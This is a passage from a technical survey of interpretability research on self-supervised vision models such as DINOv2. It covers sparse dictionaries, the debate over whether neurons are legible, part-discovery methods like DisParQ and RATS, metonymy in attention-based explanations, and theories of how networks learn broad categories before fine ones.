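Stable dictionary entries aren't necessarily correct. K-means would also return similar clusters on every run if the data had strong enough structure, whether or not the model used those clusters. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) states that without knowing a model's true features, researchers can't verify whether a dictionary has found them or has produced geometric artefacts of reconstruction. Olshausen and Field could test their method on artificial images with known components, but nobody has a list of the correct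 components for DINOv2.

### The case for the network's own neurons

Perhaps the main argument for dictionaries is that neurons are unreadable. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, challenged this in October 2026. He proposed, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation and that networks' neurons are mostly legible.

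He now thinks that the famous neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

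The more important evidence comes from a retrained network. Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He blames this on weak tools for examining the later layers and on ordinary faults in the architecture that made it harder for those layers to learn. He trained a new version of the same size on the same data, with later architectural improvements. By his count, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

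Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If small networks relied on superposition, their neurons should mix unrelated things more than those of large networks do. He says this doesn't happen, and that neurons in small networks cover coarser concepts instead. For example, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific kinds.

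When a neuron still seems to combine different things, he usually finds that it first detected one pattern and then came to detect related ones during training, which he calls recursive generalization. His clearest example is a language-model neuron for the letters "iy" that came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disputes how much this changes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update", and thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. This last criticism is the most damaging, because the 99 to 100 percent figure depends on that definition. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, in support of Cammarata, gives the invented example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars,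 shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, which seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces them all. But a patient observer can find something in common in almost any list, so the description is credible only if it predicts new cases, such as a response to Italian shoes and none to Japanese sports cars. Cammarata's V-shape hypothesis has some support of this kind. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron in question doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

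Nanda also objects that knowing part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since it may play a different role in combination with others. Combinations mattered in a scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied by removing units. The network recognised ski resorts with the help of several units, including ones for snow and mountains, but none of these units stood for a ski resort.

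Neurons can also look easier to interpret while remaining polysemantic. *Sparse Transformer* cites an earlier attempt to make neurons more legible with SoLU, an activation function that keeps most of their activations small. SoLU's inventors noted that reduced activity can hide polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them. Cammarata's architectural changes had a different purpose, but anyone checking his result would need to look at weak activations as well as strong ones.

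The share of interpretable neurons has risen in language models too, but the figures are hard to compare. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70 percent in a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times, and at roughly 90 percent in a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like improvement, because both the model and the tools changed.

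This evidence leaves the hypothesis largely untested for vision models trained without labels. InceptionV1 trained on labelled photographs, and its last layer feeds directly into the scores for the labels. Training therefore pushes neurons in that layer to line up with categories that people have named, whereas DINO has no such categories to match. Earlier results on networks trained without labels are mixed. Bau and colleagues found hundreds of units in GANs that matched objects and parts, but few object detectors in the self-supervised classifiers of 2017.

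Fel and colleagues found that their dictionary entries for DINOv2 spread across many of the 768 numbers in a token. This doesn't refute Cammarata, because each transformer layer also contains hidden neurons that read from the token and write back to it, and those are the closer equivalent of the neurons he studies. Researchers could match DINOv2's hidden neurons and a dictionary's features to the same annotations, then use the edited photographs from Klotz and colleagues to see which respond more reliably when a belly becomes striped or an umbrella disappears.

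### What discovered concepts are good for

Researchers have begun to use dictionary features, although this question isn't settled. Gu and colleagues cite work that uses them to identify visual biases in data, to extract biological concepts from models of microscope images, and to annotate the body features of organisms in photographs. Others change features so that a vision-language model reports fewer objects that aren't in the image, or to steer an image generator. Many of these models learned from captions, so success with them doesn't directly show what a label-free model has learned.

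A dictionary can reveal a spurious cue, a property that predicts a label only because of how people collected the photographs. Suppose a shop has 500 photographs of cameras, 450 of them with a white background, and 9,500 photographs of other products, 95 of them with a white background. A feature for white backgrounds would be active on 545 photographs, 83 percent of which would show cameras. Someone who listed the features most strongly associated with the label "camera" would find this one near the top, even if they hadn't thought of backgrounds beforehand. They could then test whether a classifier still recognised a camera on a grey background.

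A dictionary suits this kind of search because it offers thousands of candidate features to inspect, whereas a linear probe can only be fitted for a property someone has already thought of. If the concept is already known, the dictionary loses this advantage, because labelled examples can be used to find a direction for it. In tests by Klotz and colleagues, linear probes fitted to each attribute did considerably better than every CLIP dictionary. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford University, mentions a similar result for language models on AxBench, a benchmark that includes steering a model towards a given concept, where sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines. There are exceptions, such as the dictionary features that *SAeUron* used to remove objects from generated pictures, but someone who wants to detect or control cameras should first try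 a probe.

Instability also matters less when the aim is discovery. Once a dictionary has revealed the white backgrounds, anyone can confirm the pattern by counting photographs, even if a second dictionary would have missed it. But because of this instability, the lack of a camera feature in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model has no concept of cameras.

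## Parts shared by different kinds of object

A dictionary feature that is active on camera lenses could represent lenses, or it could represent cameras and happen to be active at the lens. A feature for a part should respond to that part on different kinds of object, so a lens feature should also respond to the lenses of telescopes and projectors. It should be active only on the lens. It should also stop responding if someone paints the lens out of the image, because a feature that stays active must be responding to something else. The coloured part maps from DINOv2 hint at features like this, but only in selected photographs.

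In 2015, Wang, Zhang and colleagues clustered the activations inside a classifier trained on labelled images and found clusters that matched parts of vehicles, such as wheels. In 2021, Choudhury, Laina and colleagues used a contrastive objective to divide objects into parts without part labels. The objective trains a model to give the same part similar representations in different photographs, and to give different parts different representations. Methods of this kind usually find a small, fixed set of parts for one category or dataset. A set of parts found only for birds, for example, can't show whether cameras and telescopes have a part in common, such as a lens.

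### Sixteen concepts per photograph

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) designed DisParQ to learn a larger vocabulary of parts that all the objects in a collection share. The method leaves DINOv2 frozen and learns 1,024 concepts from its patch tokens, without labels or captions. Each concept has a prototype, a list of numbers that the method compares with the tokens.

DisParQ first combines the tokens from DINOv2's last four layers and enlarges the result to a grid of 32 by 32 places. At each place *u*, the concepts compete for shares that add up to 1:

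*Aₙ(u) = exp(−‖z_u − wₙ‖²) / Σₘ exp(−‖z_u − wₘ‖²)*

Here *z_u* is the representation at that place and *wₙ* is the prototype of concept *n*. If the squared distances to three prototypes were 1, 2 and 4, and all the others were much further away, the shares would be about 71, 26 and 4 percent. The method averages each concept's share over the photograph and keeps the 16 concepts with the highest averages. During training, it adjusts these averages so that a few concepts don't dominate. The method then assigns each place to the closest of the 16 prototypes, so the regions never overlap. The 16 concepts have to cover the whole photograph, including a camera's lens, body and strap and the table behind them.

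Lenses differ from one another, so DisParQ also records how each region's average representation differs from its prototype, and rounds the difference to a code called an attribute. A small decoder is trained to reproduce DINOv2's class token from only the 16 concepts, the map of their locations and the attributes. Other training terms encourage tidy regions. One penalises neighbouring places with similar representations but different concepts, and another requires the regions to follow the picture's content when the picture is rotated or resized.

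A linear probe on the decoder's output classifies 83.2 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83.4 percent for DINOv2. So the description loses little information, but that is weak evidence that the concepts are parts. The description uses 160 bits for the 16 concepts, 4,096 for the map and 1,536 for the attributes, while naming one of 1,000 classes takes only 10 bits. It could therefore easily hold information about the class that is unrelated to parts.

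Variants of the method confirm that a model can classify images almost as accurately when its concepts mark parts less consistently. When Pardyl and colleagues removed the penalty on untidy neighbours, linear-probe accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, but the score for how consistently one concept marks one part fell from 15.1 to about 7.2. DINOv2's tokens make such part regions possible, but the regions also depend heavily on DisParQ's own rules.

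### Scores against human part labels

The main test uses PartImageNet, a set of photographs of 158 kinds of animals, vehicles and other objects in which people have outlined 40 kinds of parts. Pardyl and colleagues compared DisParQ with three sparse autoencoders (TopK, PatchSAE and MSAE) and with the label-free first stages of two methods that learn prototypes (PIP-Net and ProtoQuant), all applied to the same DINOv2 model. They also included CFM, a dictionary for a model that learned from captions. The table shows percentages, and higher is better.

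| Method | Entries | Purity | Overlap, best concept in each picture | Overlap, one concept for all pictures | Same part retrieved first | Purity on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 1,024 | 81.5 | 36.4 | 16.3 | 79.7 | 54.5 |
| ProtoQuant | 2,048 | 82.1 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 79.2 | 24.6 |
| PIP-Net | 768 | 68.5 | 30.5 | 10.2 | 66.6 | 37.3 |
| TopK | 2,048 | 68.8 | 20.6 | 9.8 | 58.3 | 8.7 |
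| PatchSAE | 49,152 | 76.2 | 24.7 | 4.4 | 48.6 | 6.9 |
| MSAE | 8,192 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 41.2 | 15.1 |
| CFM | 8,192 | 54.7 | 22.9 | 12.4 | 31.6 | 16.1 |

Purity is the share of the outlined area that would get the right name if each concept took the name of the part it covers most often. A method can raise this score by splitting parts into fragments. If every lens had its own concept, purity would be perfect, but no two cameras would share anything. In single training runs, enlarging DisParQ's bank from 1,024 to 8,192 concepts raised purity from 81.5 to 85.5 percent but lowered the overlap for one concept across all pictures from 16.3 to 5.8.

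The two overlap columns report the intersection over union between concept regions and human outlines. The first allows a different concept to match the part in each picture, while the second requires the same concept in every picture. DisParQ scores highest in both, but its second score is less than half its first. It often finds a region that roughly fits a part but assigns similar parts in other pictures to a different concept.

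For the retrieval test, the researchers described each of 3,524 outlined parts by the mixture of concepts inside it, then ranked the parts in other photographs by similarity. DisParQ's top result was the same kind of part 79.7 percent of the time. A baseline that used only which parts tend to occur together, roughly equivalent to using the broad kind of object, was right 43.9 percent of the time. MSAE and CFM scored below this baseline. ProtoQuant's top result was right almost as often as DisParQ's, within half a point, but DisParQ did better over the whole ranking, with an average precision of 30.5 against 22.7. Both average precision figures are low because two regions with no concept in common have a similarity of zero, even if both show heads.

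The bird photographs have 15 marked points, such as the beak and the tail, instead of outlines. For each concept, the researchers took up to ten pictures in which it was strongest, put a small window around its peak and checked how often the window contained the same body part. DisParQ's lead is largest on this test. Its concepts did less well at predicting exact positions. A regression from the concept maps to the marked points had an average error of 9.4 percent of the image size, compared with 9.9 percent for PIP-Net and 2.9 percent for a method trained with bird species labels and larger images.

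In one study, 120 people saw examples of a concept and chose which of four regions in a new picture matched it. They chose correctly 69 percent of the time for DisParQ's concepts, 60 percent for PIP-Net's and 53 percent for CFM's. Guessing would give 25 percent. They also rated DisParQ's concepts as the most consistent.

The comparison isn't entirely even. The sparse autoencoders were trained to reconstruct tokens, with no reward for tidy regions. The researchers limited three of the dictionaries to their 16 strongest concepts per picture only after training. However, CFM's dictionary had not trained on these photographs, and the researchers chose the best-scoring version of each sparse autoencoder, which favours the autoencoders.

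### Labels that penalise a shared wheel

PartImageNet's labels limit how well any of these scores can measure whether a concept covers parts shared by different kinds of object. The dataset divides its 40 part labels among 11 broad groups of object, so a car's tyre and a bicycle's tyre have different labels. A concept that covers the tyres of vans, buses and racing cars gets full credit, but one that also covers bicycle tyres loses points.

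The scores measure whether a concept carries over from one bird to another or one car to another, but they penalise concepts shared by different kinds of object, such as a single concept for the lenses of cameras and telescopes. The measure for one concept across all pictures averages its overlap with a labelled part over every picture in which either appears. Suppose a general wheel concept overlaps the tyres with a score of 0.6 in 50 pictures of cars and 50 of bicycles. For "car tyre", the bicycle pictures count as zero, so the wheel concept scores 0.3, while a concept active only on car tyres would score 0.6. The retrieval test also counts it as a mistake when a car tyre retrieves a bicycle tyre.

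### Making patches communicate through parts

DisParQ looks for parts in a model that has finished training. In *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers*, Yang, Neskovic and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself so that it would group patches as it learned. Every patch in an ordinary vision transformer can take information directly from every other patch, but in RATS, patches can exchange information only through a smaller number of extra tokens called registers. DINOv2 can also have registers, but its patches can still exchange information directly.

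In each layer, the registers collect information from the patches, exchange it with one another, and send it back to the patches. The small version of RATS has 96 registers for an image's 196 patches. The registers are divided among six attention heads, with 16 in each, and during the exchange step they share information directly only with registers in the same head. Yang and colleagues trained the model on ImageNet with the original DINO objective, using the average of the final registers in place of the class token. The objective has no term for parts or regions.

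The researchers tested what the registers had learned by assigning each patch to the register it most resembled and comparing the resulting regions with outlines in five photo collections. Another segmentation model supplied the outlines for two of the collections. The large version of RATS averaged 39.5 percent overlap, 12 points more than AdaSlot, the best earlier method they tested. But RATS had 192 registers and AdaSlot had 33 slots, and the measure lets several regions match the same outline, which favours models with more regions. With 33 registers, RATS scored 37.3 percent, and its lead shrank to about 10 points. On a measure that penalises splitting, the 192-register model and AdaSlot scored almost the same, at 19.6 and 19.3.

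RATS splits objects heavily. The small model's average overlap fell from 36.6 to 25.6 percent when each region could match only one outline and each outline only one region. Under this stricter rule, with only six regions kept for each model, RATS still beat a DINO transformer of the same size by 23.1 to 19.3 percent. The design therefore seems to help, but by less than the headline figure suggests. The overlap peaked at around 160 to 180 passes through the data and then declined through pass 300, so further progress on DINO's training task didn't keep improving the regions.

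Yang and colleagues also built a dictionary of 4,096 entries from the registers and named each entry after the PartImageNet part that its registers attended to most. Entries named for car tyres were active on bicycle wheels, and entries named for bicycle tyres were active on vans and buses. In a picture of a Pegasus, separate entries marked the horse's head, the horse's body and the bird's wings. These are the most direct examples of different kinds of object sharing a part, although the researchers selected them. The names are also imprecise, because on average only about 32 percent of the registers assigned to an entry attended to the part it was named after, compared with 15 percent for a random baseline.

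The researchers then averaged the entries for each part and measured how similar the averages were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Bird head and bird body | 0.84 |
| Snake head and snake body | 0.72 |
| Bottle mouth and bottle body | 0.62 |
| Car tyre and bicycle tyre | 0.43 |
| Bird head and biped head | 0.27 |

Yang and colleagues treat the last two rows as signs of shared function and biology. But the entry for a bird's head is much closer to the one for a bird's body than to the one for another animal's head, so the entries seem to represent the kind of object more strongly than the part. Loose naming could explain some of this, because entries named "bird head" may include many registers that attended to bodies. One would also expect this pattern if each part carried information about the whole object.

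### When a part stands for the whole

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the representation of a bird's wing also describes its beak. Metonymy is a figure of speech in which something stands for a thing it is connected with, as "the crown" does for a monarch.

They used bird photographs annotated with attributes of particular parts, such as the colour of the wing, and photographs of faces annotated with attributes such as wearing a hat or smiling. A part-discovery model divided each bird or face into regions. For each region, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes of every part, then calculated part specificity:

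*specificity = accuracy from the right part − accuracy from the other parts*

Accuracy here is average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. If the wing region scored 0.60 at predicting wing colour and the other regions scored 0.58, the specificity would be 0.02. A low value doesn't prove that information has moved between the parts, because birds with black heads may often have black wings. The researchers therefore needed a version in which information could not move between parts.

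In the ordinary version, which the researchers call late masking, the model processes the whole picture and they then average the patch tokens inside a region. In early masking, they block attention between regions at every layer. Each region gets its own copy of the class token, which can draw only on patches in that region. Any remaining ability to predict beak colour from the wing must come from the wing's appearance.

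| Model | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |

Faces provide strong evidence. Wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling, and with early masking, the region that contains an attribute predicts it much better than other regions do. With late masking, that advantage almost disappears, so the tokens around the mouth must carry information about the hat. The effect appears in models trained with and without captions. It also appeared in two other models tested with both early and late masking, although their developers had designed them to keep information more local.

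Early masking improves specificity less on birds than on faces. Aniraj and colleagues say it gives about three times the specificity of late masking on birds, but for the models in the table the ratio ranges from 1.2 for the masked autoencoder to 3.7 for DINOv3. They attribute the smaller effect to the strong correlations between the colours of a bird's parts. The comparison is also confounded because late masking averages patch tokens while early masking reads a class token. That could account for some of the difference in specificity, though it is unlikely to explain the tenfold gap on faces.

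The same problem affected chest X-rays. In RAD-DINO, a model trained on such images, the region that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area marked by radiologists 53 percent of the time with late masking and 62 percent with early masking. A classifier could appear to rely on one part of the chest while using information from elsewhere, such as a drainage tube.

DINO's training task gives one reason to expect this, because it rewards the student network for matching, from a crop of the lens, the teacher network's output for the whole camera. Attention also makes it easy to copy information from the camera's body into the lens tokens.

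### A lens feature or a camera feature

The result affects how to interpret DisParQ, which takes its concepts from DINOv2's tokens. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that context can leak into a region, so the map doesn't show which pixels a concept depends on. They also note that the attributes keep some of the frozen model's class structure. An attribute that appears to describe the type of wheel may therefore describe the type of car.

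It also affects their method for explaining a classification, which removes one concept from the description and measures how much the score for the predicted class drops. If removing the head of a kite (the bird) lowers the score for "kite", the decoder relied on the region labelled as the head, but the information in that region could have come from the wings.

Metonymy doesn't rule out part features, though. Aniraj and colleagues tested the average of whole tokens, and a token can contain both a lens feature and a camera feature. A linear classifier could detect either one. To learn whether a particular feature represents the part, researchers have to test that feature itself. Its overlap with outlined lenses can't show this, because a camera feature that is active only at the lens would also match the outlines perfectly.

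A good first test is early masking, which here lets the model use only the patches on the lens. If the feature switches off, it depended on the rest of the camera. If it stays on, the result is less clear, because a lens alone may be enough to suggest a camera. Moving and replacing the lens distinguishes these possibilities better. The predictions below are for the feature's activation where the lens is or used to be. They include a third candidate, a feature that requires both a lens and a camera.

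| Picture | Lens feature | Camera feature located at the lens | Feature for camera lenses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens on a camera | active | active | active |
| Lens on a telescope or projector | active | inactive | inactive |
| Camera with the lens painted out | inactive | active | inactive |

The Pegasus is a picture of this kind, with a bird's wings on a horse. The wing entry was active on it, which suggests that the entry doesn't depend on the rest of a bird being present. But one picture is too few to establish a rule, and the entry might have responded to feathers. Image-editing models like the one Klotz and colleagues used to change birds' bellies could produce hundreds of such pairs by moving lenses between cameras, telescopes and projectors.

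## From particular things to broad categories

A part such as a lens can belong to several kinds of object, and an object can belong to several categories at once. A reflex camera, for example, is also a camera and a device. A model's representation can encode all three categories, but it is harder to show that the model has a separate feature for each.

### Three levels in one representation

Under the linear representation hypothesis, an object's representation could be the sum of one direction for each category it belongs to. The table gives invented values.

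| | Device | Camera | Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex camera | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compact camera | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rabbit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe for cameras uses only the middle column. The squared distance from the reflex camera to the compact camera is 1, to the bicycle 2, and to the rabbit 3, so narrow groups lie inside broader ones.

A model could also lack directions for broad categories. If it had one feature for reflex cameras, one for compacts and one for instant cameras, a linear probe could still detect cameras by adding up the three. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model has a camera feature. To show that it does, researchers have to find a single feature that is active on every kind of camera and on little else.

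Researchers can test the distances without finding any features. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared networks with people's judgements of how similar pictures of objects are. Self-supervised models formed coarse clusters that aligned modestly with human categories, especially when their training pushed the representations of different photographs apart. The paper suggests that infants may form broad categories in a similar way before they learn words, but it doesn't test this on data from infants.

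### Matching features to a taxonomy

ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree according to what is a kind of what. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this tree to look for broad categories in a DINOv2 model with 40 layers. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the class token at each layer, with 12,288 entries in each dictionary. For each dictionary feature, they listed the ImageNet classes *C* on which it was active and found the narrowest WordNet category *h* that includes them all. They then calculated

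*coverage = |C| / |L(h)|*

where *L(h)* is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category. They also counted the steps in the tree between the classes and *h*, which indicates how broad the category is.

Suppose the tree had three classes of camera among 500 classes of device. A feature active on all three cameras and nothing else would have a coverage of 3/3 = 1, and one active on only two of them would have 0.67. If the first feature were also active on toasters, the narrowest shared category would be "device", and the feature's coverage would fall to 4/500 = 0.008. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that a single stray class can make a feature's score too low. The score is also too high for a feature active on only one class, which automatically gets 1.

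In the early layers, the class token held almost no information about the photograph. The autoencoders could reconstruct the token with very few active entries, and linear probes could not classify the photograph from it. This makes sense because a transformer starts with the same class token for every image and adds information to it layer by layer.

By layer 24, most of the active features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven species of bird, with a coverage of 0.119, which implies that ImageNet has 59 classes of bird. At layer 36, Olson and colleagues found 90 features that were active on more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. These included features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion says that early layers match the hierarchy better, which contradicts these results.)

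Ninety features are less than 1 percent of the dictionary, although the strict measure probably excludes others that nearly match a category. Complete coverage is also easiest for a small category, such as one with two classes. The paper doesn't say how strongly or how often a feature must be active on a class for the class to count, and a different rule could change the number considerably.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since very few pairs of ImageNet classes form a complete category. Shared appearance is more plausible. Warships look alike, and so do most woodwind instruments, so a feature for a shared shape would match the taxonomy without representing what the things are. Whales and sharks are a better test because they have similar outlines but are far apart in WordNet. DINOv2 had a separate feature for each group, but photographs of whales and sharks may differ in ways other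 than outline, such as whether the animal is at the surface.

The level at which categories appear also depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, because larger dictionaries leave more room for feature splitting. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the model's own dimensions, one at a time, on 12 broad groups of ImageNet classes. It measures how often a dimension ranks a picture from the group above a picture from outside it. Guessing would give 0.50.

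| Group | Best dimension, DINOv2 | Best dimension, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | 0.819 | 0.808 |
| Cats | 0.780 | 0.807 |
| Furniture | 0.749 | 0.729 |
| Musical instruments | 0.721 | 0.802 |
| Birds | 0.701 | 0.744 |
| Vehicles | 0.667 | 0.737 |
| Dogs | 0.666 | 0.758 |

DINOv2 scored above 0.70 for 9 of the 12 groups, and a transformer with the same architecture trained on ImageNet's labels did so for 11. *The Signs Were Always There* concludes that labels sharpen an organisation that exists without them. The scores fit that conclusion, but they are low. Even the best dimension for primates ranks almost one pair in five in the wrong order, so no single dimension of DINOv2 reliably detects any of these groups. A weighted sum of several dimensions could do better. Human categories also influenced the choice of DINOv2's training images.

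### What a model confuses with what

A model's mistakes also give evidence about its categories. Someone who mistakes a reflex camera for a compact has still recognised a camera. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a measure for models that output a probability for each class. It adds up the probabilities of related classes to get a probability for each broader category, then calculates how much of the model's uncertainty disappears.

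Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 60 percent chance of showing a reflex camera, 20 percent a compact and 20 percent an instant camera. Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, is 1.37 bits. Adding the three percentages gives "camera" 100 percent, and the uncertainty drops to zero. If the same percentages went to a reflex camera, a mushroom and an elephant, using broader categories would remove none of the 1.37 bits. The top answer and its probability are the same in both cases, but the model's confusion follows human categories only in the first.

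Boggust and colleagues tested a small convolutional network trained with labels on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs with 100 classes in 20 groups. The network classified 67.7 percent of the test photographs correctly. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping those classes as "people" removed 74 percent of its uncertainty. For nearly half of all photographs, the network concentrated its probability on a single class or group, but these photographs accounted for only 18 percent of its mistakes. In half its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated categories.

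A mismatch can come from the human categories rather than the model. The network divided its probability for one picture between shark, whale and dolphin, which look similar at 32 pixels across. CIFAR-100 puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals. The dataset also requires exactly five classes in every group, so it splits vehicles arbitrarily into two groups. Boggust and colleagues suggest replacing the human categories with visual ones if the task doesn't depend on biological distinctions.

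The method examines a model's outputs, not its internal features, and DINO doesn't output probabilities for named classes. A linear probe could supply them, but it would learn from labels and might itself introduce some of the structure. Caron and colleagues tested DINO with a vote among the 20 nearest labelled photographs, which would be a better substitute because it requires no further training. Twelve votes for reflex camera and four each for compact camera and instant camera would give the same 60, 20 and 20 percent.

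### Why broad distinctions can come first

Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, for example telling animals from plants before birds from fish. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) showed that a very simple network learns in the same order and explained why. The network receives an item, such as "canary", and predicts a list of its properties, such as "can fly". It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so its prediction for an input *x* is *W₂W₁x*. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual properties.

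The theory starts from a table of which items have which properties. Singular value decomposition breaks such a table into modes, each of which links a weighted group of items to a weighted group of properties. The singular value *s* of a mode measures how much of the table it accounts for. If the weights start close to zero, the network learns each mode separately, and the strength *a* of a mode in the network follows

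*τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)*

where *τ* sets the unit of time. Growth depends on *a* itself because the two layers multiply each other, so the correction to one layer is small while the weights in the other are still small. A mode therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Starting from a small value *ε*, it gets within *ε* of its full strength after a time of about

*t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)*

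The network finishes learning stronger modes sooner, whereas a network with a single layer of weights would learn all the modes at nearly the same time, in about *τ* ln(*s*/*ε*).

An invented table with four items and six parts shows how this produces categories.

| | Lens | Shutter button | Prism hump | Wheels | Handlebars | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex camera | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
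| Compact camera | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Motorcycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cameras and the vehicles have no parts in common, so each pair can be solved separately. The reflex camera has three parts, the compact has two, and they share two. The singular values of the camera modes then satisfy

*(3 − s²)(2 − s²) = 2²*

which gives *s²* = 4.56 or 0.44, and *s* = 2.14 or 0.66. The vehicles have the same pattern of shared parts and give the same two values. The stronger mode of each pair covers what the two items share, and the weaker one separates them. With *ε* = 0.001, the network needs a time of 3.6*τ* for the broad modes and 9.8*τ* for the fine ones, or 2.7 times as long. The ratio approaches 3.2 as the starting weights get smaller, so the network learns "camera" about three times sooner than the difference between a reflex camera and a compact.

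If we add "device" as a seventh property that all four items share, the strongest mode, at 2.92, represents what they have in common. The next mode, at 2.14, separates cameras from vehicles, and the fine distinctions are still below 0.7. The finished network contains all three levels as separate modes of the same weights.

Between the two stages, the original network with six parts makes a characteristic mistake, as its predictions for the cameras show.

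| Predicted part | Reflex, broad mode only | Compact, broad mode only | Reflex, both modes | Compact, both modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 1.11 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Shutter button | 1.11 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Prism hump | 0.62 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 |

Halfway through training, the network predicts about half a prism hump for the compact camera, although no example had one. It has learned that cameras tend to have humps, but not yet which ones do. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, a network temporarily predicts that a salmon can fly.

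### When the order changes

The broad modes come first only because of how the parts are distributed. If the reflex camera had six parts of its own instead of one, the stronger camera mode would weight it at 0.96 and the compact at only 0.29. The network would then mostly learn about the reflex camera before it learned what cameras share. Saxe and colleagues show more generally that middle or narrow categories can have the largest singular values when they differ sharply from one another. They suggest this may be why people often find it easiest to name things at a middle level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin".

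Some categories may be too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of *K_o* objects that tend to share *K_f* properties, hidden in a noisy table of *N_o* objects and *N_f* properties. The network can find it only if

*SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f) > 1*

*SNR* is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the shared properties are more common inside the category than outside it. In a table of 1,000 objects and 1,600 properties with an *SNR* of 1, a category of 40 objects sharing 40 properties scores 1.26, so the network learns it, but a category of 30 objects sharing 30 properties scores 0.71, so it doesn't. By this reasoning, a model could fail to learn a rare kind of object even if the object's parts reliably occur together.

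### Photographs without part lists

The theory assumes that a person has already described every item. The network receives "reflex camera" as its own input, unlike any other, and "has a lens" as a target to predict, which makes this supervised learning. A model trained on unlabelled photographs has neither. It must learn that two pictures show the same kind of thing, even though a black camera may resemble a black handbag more than a silver camera. Saxe and colleagues found that such similarities between inputs can speed up or slow down learning, depending on whether they match the distinctions that matter for the task. Real networks also have nonlinear layers, so their modes may not develop independently.

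There is a closer equivalent for unlabelled images. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, analysed a linear version of Barlow Twins, a view-matching method. Its training minimises

*‖WΓWᵀ − I‖²*

where *W* contains the weights and *Γ* records how the numbers in one view of a photograph vary together with those in the other. The identity matrix *I* makes each output agree between the two views while differing from the other outputs. Starting from small weights, the model learns the patterns in *Γ* one at a time, and the time for each is roughly proportional to 1/*γ*, where *γ* is the pattern's strength. Simon and colleagues then trained deep convolutional networks with three view-matching methods and saw the representations gain one dimension after another. The steps were clearest with small starting weights but still appeared with ordinary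 settings.

So a model can learn the strongest patterns first without labels. Here, that order results from the training objective and doesn't depend on having several layers. But the strongest patterns in photographs aren't necessarily broad categories. To be strong in *Γ*, a pattern has to vary a lot between photographs and survive cropping, as overall brightness and colour do. Simon and colleagues don't test whether any of the patterns correspond to categories.

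Photographs also contain relations that a taxonomy leaves out. Cameras often appear with tripods, but a tripod isn't a kind of camera. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) tested whether a range of self-supervised models captured category membership and co-occurrence, using objects that a segmentation model had cut out of photographs. The main network mostly captured an object's category. The projection head, a few extra layers added on top during training, specialised in which categories occur together. They also varied how often objects appeared together in the training images, and found that learning these associations can make category representations emerge considerably faster. A group of features that are active on the same photographs may therefore reflect a shared setting rather than a broader category.

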